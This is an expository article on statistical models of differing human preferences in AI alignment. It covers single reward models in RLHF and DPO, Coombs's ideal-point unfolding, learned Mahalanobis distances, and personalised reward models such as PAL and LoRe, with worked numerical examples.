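# Ideal point and metric learning models of diverse preferences in AI alignment

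## How a single reward model treats disagreement

Ideal point, metric learning and mixture models are statistical models of how people's preferences differ. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, use them to describe how different people choose between a language model's answers. Each model gives every person a location, or a short list of weights, in a space that all people share. Developers usually take a simpler approach: they fit one scoring function to everyone's pooled choices and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. Ideal point, metric learning and mixture models borrow most of their methods from this approach.

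### From choices to a score

After its initial training, a language model continues text the way web pages do, which is often not what a user wants. Nobody can fully specify what the user wants, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for training software agents from such comparisons. A human overseer compares two short stretches of behaviour, and the agent learns a reward function, which assigns numbers to behaviour and gives the preferred stretch the higher number. The formal set-up has one overseer, so the question of whose reward function to learn does not arise.

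Disagreement does arise with language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from a pool of hired labelers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. Their system, InstructGPT, set the pattern for most later work. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine) and used the pairs to train a reward model, a function that scores a response to a prompt. Finally, they trained the language model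 to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced. Inside the network a prompt and response become an embedding, a long vector of numbers that represents the text. Stiennon and colleagues put a linear layer on top, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers and returns a single score:

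r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x, y) the embedding and w the list of weights; a higher score means a better response. Training adjusts both w and the network that produces φ. The model uses the same w for everybody. Many models of personal difference keep a shared φ but give each person their own parameters, such as an ideal point, which is the location of the response that person would like best.

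To get from scores to choices, both teams used the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores and on nothing else:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the gap between the scores is 0, the chance that a person picks A is 50%; a gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person picks A. Adding ten points to every score changes no gap, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

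In the last step of RLHF the language model does not chase the score without restraint. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise for a response y is

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀(y | x) the probability under the starting model, and β the weight of the penalty. They gave two reasons for it. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model had its training, where its scores deserve some trust.

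*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a variant, DPO, that has no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give a short derivation in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. One can therefore write the Bradley-Terry probability in terms of the language model's probabilities and train on the comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one implicit score for everyone, so what follows about disagreement applies to it as well.

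### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 people each compare answer A with answer B. Sixty of them always prefer A and forty always prefer B. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the loss is

−60 · ln σ(d) − 40 · ln σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6, that is, at d = ln(60/40) = 0.405.

Suppose instead that each of a hundred people mildly prefers A and picks it six times in ten. On average they also cast 60 votes for A and 40 for B, so the fitted gap is again 0.405. The reward model is therefore the same whether people are split into two firm camps or all lean slightly towards A. Adding more people would not help, because the fit depends only on the share of votes for A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats reward learning as a kind of voting, notes that most of the methods it covers take this share as their only input.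 Telling the two populations apart would require knowing which choices came from the same person.

Reward models are commonly judged by reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. On this pair, a universal reward, fitted to everyone's pooled choices, ranks A first and is right 60% of the time in either population. A model given each person's identity could be right every time with the settled camps, but could not beat 60% with the wavering crowd, however much information it had about them. Low accuracy for a universal reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence that personal models would do better.

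*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms, between label noise, where annotators make mistakes, and preference ambiguity, where one reader welcomes a detailed answer that another finds too long. The score gap preserves a trace of the disagreement, but standard practice tends to erase even that. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote among annotators before training. The 60–40 split in our example then becomes a win for A, and the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

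*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared reward gaps on pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they split, using two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The gaps were similar, both for models trained on majority labels and for models trained on all the individual labels, although training on every vote should make the gap small on a divided pair. A likely reason is that a network generalises across pairs, whereas the arithmetic above fits each pair separately. If longer answers won in most of the training pairs, the network will give a long answer a clearly higher reward even on a pair where readers disagree about length.

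### Three things one might want instead

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that RLHF fits a model to the "average" preference and discards informative human variation. They define three kinds of pluralism, and the choice among them depends on what one wants from the model.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply, so in the example it presents both A and B. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a given perspective or set of values, so it gives A for a member of the sixty and B for a member of the forty. A distributionally pluralistic model, sampled many times, gives each answer as often as some chosen population would, so about 60 samples in 100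 are A, whoever is asking.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge limits to all three approaches. A reply that lists every view may make a weak one seem as credible as the rest. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives are allowed, and broad labels such as nationality can reduce people to stereotypes. Matching a population requires choosing one, and reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion. The three approaches are also not always compatible, since a model that puts both answers into every reply will not produce A alone in 60 replies out of 100.

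Models of how individuals differ are relevant to steerable and distributional output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as a form of steerable pluralism that targets a particular user. To personalize its output, a system needs information about that user's preferences, while distributional output requires information about how preferences vary across the whole population. An Overton reply requires neither, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RLHF may already encourage such replies to the extent that people like them.

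### The case for one reward

One advantage of a universal reward is that everyone's comparisons help train the same set of parameters. Even if only 100 people had supplied the 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, each would have made fewer than 650 on average, and an ordinary chatbot user will make far fewer careful choices than that. The amount of data also seems to matter more than how clean it is. The reward model got worse when Stiennon and colleagues removed the labels their workers were less confident about, and removing the workers who agreed least with the others did not help.

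The pooled model can also predict the preferences of people outside its training data, at least when they are similar to the labelers in it. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on the held-out group. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned was shared across labelers. But the labelers were a narrow sample. The company had screened them, partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and had given them all the same detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

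A single reward also makes testing easier, because the developer can examine the one resulting model for false or dangerous answers before release. If the model's behaviour shifts with each user's inferred tastes, the developer has much more behaviour to examine, and some of it will appear only for unusual users. A universal reward still allows some adaptation. It scores a response to a prompt, so the score can reflect preferences that users state in the prompt, such as "keep it short", and leaves out only those they don't state.

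The argument most relevant to these models is that much disagreement does not come from differences in taste. Researchers on the summarization project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed a comparison, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may be politeness, but people with settled, opposed tastes would not converge so readily, so it seems that someone had often missed something in the text.

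In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same annotator had rated identical or closely similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. Ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt and response were identical but the ratings diverged, the researchers attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and one to a genuine but unsettled view. They picked these cases because the ratings diverged, so the proportions do not carry over to annotations in general. They argue that inattention alone does not explain the pattern, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks. A personal model fitted to ratings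 like these would learn how the annotator felt at the time rather than a stable preference.

However, the same study found that in PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful a prompt was, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Pooling does not cancel errors that are mostly in one direction, so a universal reward fitted to the pooled ratings will be biased in that direction too.

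Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found mostly sensible grounds for disagreement. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, and the researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. However, the researchers inferred these causes from reading the answers. A split over a long answer and a short one does not show whether either annotator would make the same choice if asked again later, which Ghafouri and colleagues tested. The two findings are compatible, since a person can have a real preference for shorter answers and still apply it inconsistently.

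Direct estimates of label noise also do not show how much disagreement is error and how much reflects real differences in preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in common preference datasets anywhere from slight to nearly half. A pairwise label alone cannot distinguish a minority preference from an accidental choice, so these estimates may well count some minority preferences as noise.

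Real annotators, then, probably resemble a mixture of the two groups of a hundred in the example, but nobody can determine the proportions from pooled choices. Two questions remain for models that give each person their own position. The first is whether they can learn how a person differs from the rest from the few choices that person is willing to make. The second is whether, if they can, this changes what the language model writes.

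## Ideal points and learned distances

In 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs published a model that places people and options in a shared space. Each person has an ideal point and, of any two options, prefers the one nearer to it. The model lets people's preferences differ widely. Coombs's former student Tversky (1992) explains in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* that the model gets its force from the assumption of a common space, which limits the rankings that can occur.

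### Unfolding

In *ABCD Animation*, Gonzalez retells one of Coombs's early examples, in which five cups of coffee contain from zero to four teaspoons of sugar. Someone whose ideal is two teaspoons ranks the cup with two first, then the cups with one and three, and the cups with zero and four last. Coombs pictured this as folding the line of sugar amounts at the person's ideal point, so that the cups fall in order of distance from the fold (original description quoted in Busing, 2010, *Advances in Multidimensional Unfolding*). A researcher sees only the folded line, which is each person's ranking, and has to recover the line that everyone shares. Coombs named the method "unfolding" after this step.

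The step is possible because a line rules out most rankings. If three candidates differ only in how far left or right they stand, a voter on the far left ranks them left, centre, right; a voter on the far right ranks them in reverse; and a voter near the middle puts the centre first. Nobody can put the centre last, since no point on the line is closer to both the left and right candidates than to the centre one. That leaves four of the six rankings, and with four candidates at most seven of the 24 are possible. If real rankings fit such a pattern, the researcher can recover the order of the candidates without knowing beforehand who is on the left.

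Rankings also carry some information about distance. Suppose four options A, B, C and D lie in that order on a line, and someone prefers C to B but A to D. The first preference puts this person's ideal point to the right of the midpoint between B and C, and the second puts it to the left of the midpoint between A and D. So B + C < A + D, which rearranges to B − A < D − C. This means the gap between C and D is wider than the gap between A and B.

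Other researchers soon extended unfolding to several dimensions, where it was much harder to use. In a standard test case, the algorithm must place 42 people and the 15 breakfast items they ranked on a map. Busing describes how such algorithms often returned what he calls degenerate solutions, in which the distances between people and items are all nearly equal. Because the algorithm could also rescale the rank numbers until they were nearly equal, these solutions fit the rankings perfectly but gave no information about people's preferences. Models of preferences over language-model responses have less freedom to produce such solutions when they take the positions of the responses from an existing network and estimate only the people's positions and the distance rule.

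Political scientists made the most use of ideal points. In *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, Poole and Rosenthal used a program they named NOMINATE to estimate positions for members of the US Congress and for the proposals before them from recorded votes alone. In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) fitted one dimension to 444,326 individual votes in the 106th House of Representatives and classified 89.9% of them correctly. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because they kept every vote that was not unanimous, and always guessing the majority works well on lopsided votes. They also had to set the mean of the legislators' positions to zero and their variance to one by convention, because votes determine neither the zero point of the line nor its unit of length. Even so, one number per legislator accounts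 for a great deal of voting. But legislators vote hundreds of times, and nobody has comparable records for the users of a chatbot.

### Peaks and slopes

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues ends in a weighted sum of features. If one feature is the length of the answer, no weight can make 300 words the best length, because each extra word changes the score by the same amount. The best answer is the longest one the language model can write if the weight is positive, and the shortest if it is negative.

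An ideal point model can do this easily. Measure length ℓ in hundreds of words and score an answer by its squared distance from the ideal, with a minus sign so that higher is still better:

r = −(ℓ − 3)²

An answer of 300 words then scores 0, one of 100 words scores −4 and one of 900 words scores −36. Liking rises to a peak and falls on both sides, a shape that Coombs and his successors call single-peaked. Tversky contrasts this with money, which everybody wants more of, and pain, which everybody wants less of. Coombs explained the peak by arguing that good things satiate and bad things escalate. For example, the third paragraph of an explanation usually helps less than the first, while the burden of reading keeps growing, and at some length the added benefit equals the added burden.

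A preference that rises steadily with length is a limiting case of one that peaks. For someone whose ideal answer is 10,000 words long, going from 100 to 300 words improves the score by 392, and going from 300 to 500 improves it by 384. Over the lengths anyone is likely to see, this person wants longer answers. The contrast between a slope and a peak is also less sharp in a neural network, which can compute a feature that peaks at 300 words and reward it through a linear layer. But that feature peaks at the same length for every user, and ideal point models are meant to let the peak vary between users.

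### Why the distance itself has to be learned

"Nearer" has an obvious meaning when there is one feature, but with two it depends on how much a step along each feature counts. Euclidean distance counts the steps equally, so changing the unit of length from words to characters can change which of two answers is nearer to a person's ideal. Political scientists partly avoid this problem by estimating the positions of proposals from the votes, which lets them arrange the space so that Euclidean distance fits. The embedding of a response, by contrast, comes from a network trained to predict text. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) warn in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that Euclidean distance between such embeddings may not match the similarities that people perceive.

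Xu and Davenport (2020) raise a second objection to Euclidean distance in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, which is that it treats each feature separately. A shoe buyer may want one material at $50 and a different one at $200, but under Euclidean distance the best material cannot depend on the price.

The usual remedy is a Mahalanobis distance. Write a for the embedding of answer A and u for a person's ideal point. The distance between them is

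d(a, u) = √( (a − u)ᵀ M (a − u) )

where M is a symmetric table of numbers with one row and one column for each feature, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product comes out as a single number. For two features, if the answer misses the ideal by p on the first and by q on the second, the squared distance is

m₁p² + 2k·pq + m₂q²

The diagonal entries m₁ and m₂ of M weight the two features, and the off-diagonal entry k makes the features interact. M must be positive semidefinite, which means that this quantity is never negative for any p and q. If m₁ = m₂ = 1 and k = 0, M is the identity matrix and the formula gives ordinary distance.

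Coombs's own research contains a good case for the off-diagonal number. With the demographer Lolagene Coombs, his wife, he studied how many sons and daughters people in various countries wanted. Tversky reports that in every country an ideal number of children and an ideal balance between the sexes described people's preferences better than an ideal number of boys and an ideal number of girls. Suppose a family has p boys and q girls more than the parents wanted. If they care about the total with weight α and about the balance with weight β, their squared distance from the ideal is

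α(p + q)² + β(p − q)² = (α + β)p² + 2(α − β)pq + (α + β)q²

The interaction term is zero only if the two weights are equal. For parents who care mostly about the total, the penalty is 4β for having one boy too many and one girl too few, and a larger 4α for having one too many of each. A researcher who counted boys and girls separately and used Euclidean distance would treat the two families as equally far from the ideal.

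Suppose two answers to the same question are described by two features. The first is how technical the answer is, on some scale, and the second is its length in hundreds of words. A reader's ideal point is u = (1, 2). Answer A, at (2, 2), is the right length but one step too technical. Answer B, at (1, 4), is as technical as the reader wants but 200 words too long.

| M | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Preferred |
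|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1 | 4 | A |
| diagonal (9, 1) | 9 | 4 | B |

The ideal point is the same in both rows, but the second reader minds excess technicality much more than excess length, so the preference reverses. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the Bradley-Terry formula turns these numbers into probabilities. In the first row, the reward gap is 3 in favour of A, and the reader picks A about 95% of the time. In the second, it is 5 in favour of B, and the reader picks A less than 1% of the time. A choice of B alone doesn't show whether the reader wants longer answers or just strongly dislikes jargon, so one has to estimate u and M together.

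### One person's ideal point and metric

Xu and Davenport were, to their knowledge, the first to do this. They assume the positions of the items are known and use only one person's choices between pairs. If they also knew M, and exactly how much farther one item in each pair was from the ideal point, they could find u by least squares, the method used to fit a straight line. Substituting that solution back leaves equations in M alone. Real choices show only which item is nearer, so their algorithm looks for an M and a set of distances that agree with the recorded choices and come close to satisfying the equations. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Once they have M, they solve for u.

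Xu and Davenport refine their single-step estimate by alternating between the two unknowns. They hold u fixed and improve M, then improve u, and repeat until the estimates settle. Later papers usually describe this alternation as the method itself. In simulations with five features and 100 items, it cut the error in the ideal point by nearly 60% at best, but only with between about 40 and 200 comparisons. With fewer, the choices held too little information for either version, and with more, the single step was already accurate. In simulations with two features, their method also beat two algorithms that assume Euclidean distance, and it did only slightly worse than them when the true distance was Euclidean. The simulated person chose exactly as the model assumes, so these results don't show whether real people choose this way.

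Xu and Davenport used real data from PhD admissions at Georgia Tech, treating the admissions process as a single chooser. They formed 3,333 comparisons from 100 applicants in three groups (fellowship, admitted, rejected). The estimated ideal grade average was 4.06 on a scale that stops at 4.0, which makes sense because higher grades are always better. But the estimated ideal score on the quantitative entrance test was 162.5, below the maximum of 170. The committee presumably did not prefer applicants with weaker mathematics. Xu and Davenport point out that many rejected applicants had higher test scores than some fellowship winners, because the committee also considered factors not captured by the five recorded features.

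The same could happen with answers from a language model. If long answers tend to contain more mistakes and the embedding captures length better than mistakes, a reader who dislikes mistakes will appear to prefer short answers. The fitted ideal point may still predict that reader's choices among ordinary answers, but it would be a poor guide to what to write for them, since a long answer without mistakes might please them more.

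### One metric for everybody

A metric for d features has d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 15 for the five admissions features and about eight million for an embedding of 4,000 numbers. Nobody will answer enough questions to determine eight million numbers. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) therefore give each person an ideal point but fit one metric M to everyone's answers, which divides the questions needed to learn M among the whole group. They justify this by observing that people often agree about which things are alike even when they disagree about which are good. For example, two readers can agree that a sonnet is more like a haiku than a novel and still want to read different things.

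Canal and colleagues also made the estimation simpler. Write b for the embedding of answer B. Multiplying out the squared distance from A to the ideal point gives

(a − u)ᵀM(a − u) = aᵀMa − 2aᵀMu + uᵀMu

and B gives the same expression with b in place of a. When one subtracts the second from the first, the last term cancels, because it does not depend on the answer:

d²(a, u) − d²(b, u) = aᵀMa − bᵀMb − 2(a − b)ᵀMu

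The difficulty lies in the product Mu, which multiplies two unknowns together. Canal and colleagues give the product a name of its own, v = −2Mu, and treat v as the unknown instead of u:

d²(a, u) − d²(b, u) = aᵀMa − bᵀMb + (a − b)ᵀv

The right side is now linear in the unknowns M and v, since no unknown multiplies another. Given exact differences in distance, one could find M and v by solving a set of linear equations. Given only choices, one can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over M and v, which is a convex problem. The ideal point is then u = −½M⁻¹v, provided that M has an inverse. If it does not, some direction in the space has no effect on distance. One then cannot learn the person's position along that direction from the choices, but that position does not affect any prediction.

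The formula holds in the example. With M = diagonal (9, 1), aᵀMa is 9·4 + 1·4 = 40 and bᵀMb is 9·1 + 1·16 = 25, so the first part is 15. The reader at (1, 2) has v = (−18, −4), and a − b is (1, −2), so the second part is −18 + 8 = −10. The two parts add up to 5, which equals the difference between the squared distances, 9 − 4.

A second reader with the same metric and an ideal point at (3, 2) likes technical answers. For this reader v = (−54, −4), the second part is −46 and the total is −31, so A is much the nearer. The 15 is the same for both readers, and for any other reader who shares M. All the disagreement is in the term with v. Written as a reward, person i's score for an answer is, up to a constant,

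rᵢ(a) = −aᵀMa − vᵢᵀa

which is a quadratic score common to everyone plus a linear score that belongs to the person.

An ideal point model with a shared metric is therefore closer to an ordinary reward model than the geometry suggests. If aᵀMa is added to the embedding as a feature with the same weight for everybody, the model becomes a linear reward with personal weights on the other features. In the one-dimensional length example, −(ℓ − u)² equals −ℓ² + 2uℓ − u², where the −ℓ² term is the same for everyone and the personal part is a slope. Roll-call models have this form too. In the model of Clinton and colleagues, the chance that a legislator votes yes depends on a proposal-specific number plus the legislator's ideal point multiplied by the proposal's direction. For language models, the personal part is still as long as the embedding, which is 4,000 numbers for each user in the case above.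 PAL, a later model, shortens it by representing each person as a blend of a few prototypes.

The formula also shows the effect of averaging people's rewards. The common part stays the same and the linear parts average, so the result is the score of a person whose ideal point is the mean of everyone's. If half the users want 100 words and half want 500, the average reward peaks at 300, a length no user prefers. A universal reward fitted to pooled choices need not peak at exactly the same point, because choices don't record how strongly people feel. For example, the two groups would split evenly between 100 words and 300, even though the average reward is higher at 300.

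All this depends on squaring the distance. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) observe in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* that voting models typically assume the shape of the curve around the ideal point rather than estimate it. The two common assumptions are the quadratic used here and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve in NOMINATE. Both favor the nearer answer, so the choice between them matters only for a person who sometimes picks the farther one. Under the quadratic rule, a reader who wants 200 words is far surer when choosing between 1,000 and 1,200 words than between 200 and 400, because the squared distances, with length in hundreds of words, differ by 36 in the first case and 4 in the second. Under a Gaussian curve of ordinary width, the same reader would hardly care about the first choice because both answers are far too long. The Gaussian seems more plausible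 for readers of chatbot answers, but under it the term uᵀMu no longer drops out and the convenient algebra is lost.

### What a shared metric leaves out

The two readers in the table had the same ideal point and different metrics. A model with one shared metric can account for their disagreement only by giving them different ideal points, and a few more choices can make that impossible. Suppose the reader who minds jargon prefers B to A, and prefers an answer at (1, 2) to answers at (0, 2) and (1, 3). With M equal to the identity, the last two preferences require an ideal point with a first coordinate above 0.5 and a second below 2.5. But if the second coordinate is below 2.5, preferring B to A requires a first coordinate below 0.5, so no ideal point produces all three choices. A specialist and a beginner may well have different metrics, since a specialist can see a large gap between two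 proofs that look identical to a beginner.

Sharing M also limits how the model can represent differences in how carefully people answer. In Xu and Davenport's error-free setting, doubling M changes no choices, so the data determine M only up to scale. Under Bradley-Terry, doubling M doubles every reward gap and makes choices more consistent. A model with one M for everybody therefore cannot represent two people with the same ideal point if one answers attentively and the other answers half at random. Ghafouri and colleagues found large differences of this kind between annotators.

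A person with two separate favourites does not fit an ideal point model, whether the metric is shared or personal. For example, some readers like a one-line answer or a full explanation but nothing in between. The model rules out this pattern along any straight line in the embedding space, because a response halfway between two others is never farther from the ideal point than both of them. However, the embedding of a medium-length text need not lie halfway between those of a short text and a long one. If the network places the three answers at the corners of a triangle, any ranking of them is consistent with some ideal point. The restriction is therefore strongest when the space has few dimensions, which is also when a few choices are enough to locate a person's ideal point.

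It is harder to judge whether an ideal point can represent tastes that change with the prompt. A programmer may want long answers about code and short ones about history, and a single ideal length cannot express both. But the embedding represents both the prompt and the response, so it could in principle have separate features for the length of answers about code and about history. The programmer's ideal point could then be high on the first and low on the second. Whether an embedding contains such features depends on how the network was trained. Without them, a fitted ideal point will fall at a compromise length and predict the programmer's choices badly on both subjects.

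## Prototypes, reward factors and latent user codes

Few chatbot users will make enough choices to determine an ideal point with 4,000 coordinates. The model in *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ideal points and learned distance of Canal and colleagues but needs far fewer numbers per person, because it treats each person as a blend of a few typical people. With two typical people, a single number is enough to place anyone. The conference version, also titled *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives the model in two forms, PAL-A and PAL-B.

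### A blend of typical readers

PAL-A starts from the embedding φ(x, y). A function f, the same for all users, maps it to a point in a new space, where ordinary Euclidean distance is meant to match people's sense of similarity. The model also has K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which are typical ideal points. Person i has K user weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. The person's ideal point is the weighted average

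aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢKp_K

and the reward for a response is minus its squared distance from the ideal point, after f has mapped both:

rᵢ(x, y) = −‖f(φ(x, y)) − f(aᵢ)‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The minus sign follows the usual convention that better answers have higher rewards. Chen and colleagues leave it out, so their "reward" is smaller for better answers, and they remark in a footnote to the 2024 preprint that it could instead be called a cost.

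Suppose f leaves its input unchanged and the two features are again how technical an answer is and its length in hundreds of words. One prototype, at (1, 1), represents a preference for short, simple answers, and the other, at (3, 5), represents a preference for long, technical ones. A reader with weights 0.75 and 0.25 then has the ideal point (1.5, 2). An answer at (2, 2) gets a reward of −0.25 and an answer at (1, 4) gets −4.25, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the reader picks the first about 98% of the time. The developer only has to store the weight 0.75 for this reader, because the two weights sum to 1.

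The function f takes the place of the metric M. If f multiplies the embedding by a matrix A, the distance after mapping is a Mahalanobis distance with M = AᵀA, and PAL-A becomes the shared-metric model of Canal and colleagues with blended ideal points. In practice, f is a small two-layer neural network, which can bend the space as well as stretch it. It could, for instance, map answers of 1,000 and 1,200 words to almost the same point while keeping answers of 200 and 400 words well apart. That would correct the plain quadratic model's implausible treatment of answers that are far too long.

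Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of each form. In the Tiny versions, the language model stays frozen and training adjusts only f, the prototypes and the user weights. In the Large versions, training also adjusts the language model. With OPT-350M, a language model of about 350 million parameters, the Tiny version of PAL-A has 1.6 million trainable parameters and the Large version has 352 million. Freezing the language model reduces the compute needed for training, but f can then use only the information already in the embedding. If the embedding contains no information about whether an answer is funny, for example, no choice of f will recover it.

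### Tastes that depend on the prompt

PAL-A gives each person one ideal point for all prompts, so it suits the programmer who wants long answers about code and short ones about history only if the embedding, or f, keeps the two kinds of length apart. PAL-B builds the dependence on the prompt into the prototypes. It replaces the K fixed points with K functions g₁ to g_K, each of which takes a prompt and returns a direction:

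rᵢ(x, y) = f(y) · zᵢ(x), where zᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁g₁(x) + … + wᵢKg_K(x)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Both f and the g functions are networks on top of the language model's embeddings, but now f takes only the response as input and the g functions take only the prompt. The published formula again gives better answers smaller scores. The g functions are learned, so reversing the sign of all of them gives the version above without changing what the model can fit.

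An inner product may look like a return to the weighted sum of an ordinary reward model. But f returns only vectors of length one, so all responses lie on the surface of a sphere, and there

‖f(y) − z‖² = 1 + ‖z‖² − 2 f(y) · z

The first two terms on the right are the same for every response to a given prompt, so the response with the largest inner product is the one nearest to z. The person therefore still has an ideal point, but it moves when the prompt changes.

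A single g function can now represent a typical reader who prefers long answers about code and short answers about history, and the programmer can put all their weight on it. But the weights do not vary with the prompt, so a blend of two prototypes cannot represent someone who agrees with one about code and the other about history. The model needs a third prototype for this person.

The two forms also differ in how they treat a person with equal weights on two opposing prototypes, such as one for long answers and one for short answers. In PAL-A, this person's ideal is an answer of medium length. In PAL-B, if the two directions are exactly opposite, they cancel, so zᵢ(x) is zero and the model assigns each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They could make PAL-A competitive with it in most settings, but they warn that this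 may take extra engineering.

### Training, and placing a new person

Both forms need comparisons labeled with the person who made them. Training starts from random values. Each step draws a small batch of comparisons from many users, computes each user's ideal point or preference vector from the current weights, and scores the two responses in each comparison. It then updates the shared networks, the prototypes and the weights of the users in the batch to lower a loss, such as the usual Bradley-Terry loss. To keep each user's weights positive and summing to one, the program stores K unrestricted numbers per user and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials.

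Every comparison helps train the shared parts, but a user's weights depend directly only on that user's choices. In their runs on Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues set the learning rate for the user weights 50 times as high as for the small networks and about 500 times as high as for the language model, so that users could explore the different groups. They made only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

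To fit a new person, one freezes the shared parameters, starts from random weights and applies the same loss to that person's choices alone. Only the person's K weights change, and K − 1 of them are free because they must add up to one. In PAL-B, the gap between two rewards is then a weighted sum of K known numbers, so the task is a small logistic regression. For PAL-A with a linear f, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of choices each person must make grows with K, not with the length of the embedding. For someone who has made no choices yet, they suggest using the average of the seen users.

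### From distances to reward factors

Write e for the embedding φ(x, y). Multiplying out PAL-A's squared distance gives

−‖f(e) − f(aᵢ)‖² = −‖f(e)‖² + 2 f(aᵢ) · f(e) − ‖f(aᵢ)‖²

The last term cancels in every comparison, as in the model of Canal and colleagues, leaving a score shared by all users and an inner product specific to each user.

If f is linear, the formula simplifies further, because f(aᵢ) is then the same blend of f(p₁) to f(p_K) as aᵢ is of the prototypes. And since the weights add up to one, the shared term can go inside the sum. Up to a constant,

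rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁s₁(x, y) + … + wᵢKs_K(x, y), where s_k(x, y) = 2 f(p_k) · f(e) − ‖f(e)‖²

Each s_k is the reward of prototype k, again up to a constant, so blending ideal points is equivalent to blending rewards. An equal blend of prototypes with ideal lengths of 100 and 500 words peaks at 300 words, as does the average reward of two user groups with those ideals. If f is nonlinear, blending ideal points is no longer equivalent to blending rewards, because f of an average is not the average of the f values, but the split into a shared score and a personal inner product still holds.

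Several research groups start from the weighted sum without the geometry. In their models, s₁ to s_K are reward factors, which are scoring functions learned in training and shared by all users. A factor need not be the reward of any typical person. Designers also do not name the factors beforehand, whereas a company that trains one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness does.

The idea comes from recommender systems. A table of rewards has a row for each person and a column for each answer, and each entry is that person's reward for that answer. Each person fills in only a tiny part of their row. But if every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows, one can estimate those few rows from everybody's choices and each person's weights from their own. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that this does not carry over directly. A film service can store numbers for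 every film, but there are far too many possible prompts and answers to list. LoRe (short for low-rank reward modeling) therefore learns functions that compute the entries of the shared rows. In the experiments, each of these reward factors is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in a frozen embedding from an existing reward model. Five factors would take 20,480 shared numbers, plus five for each person.

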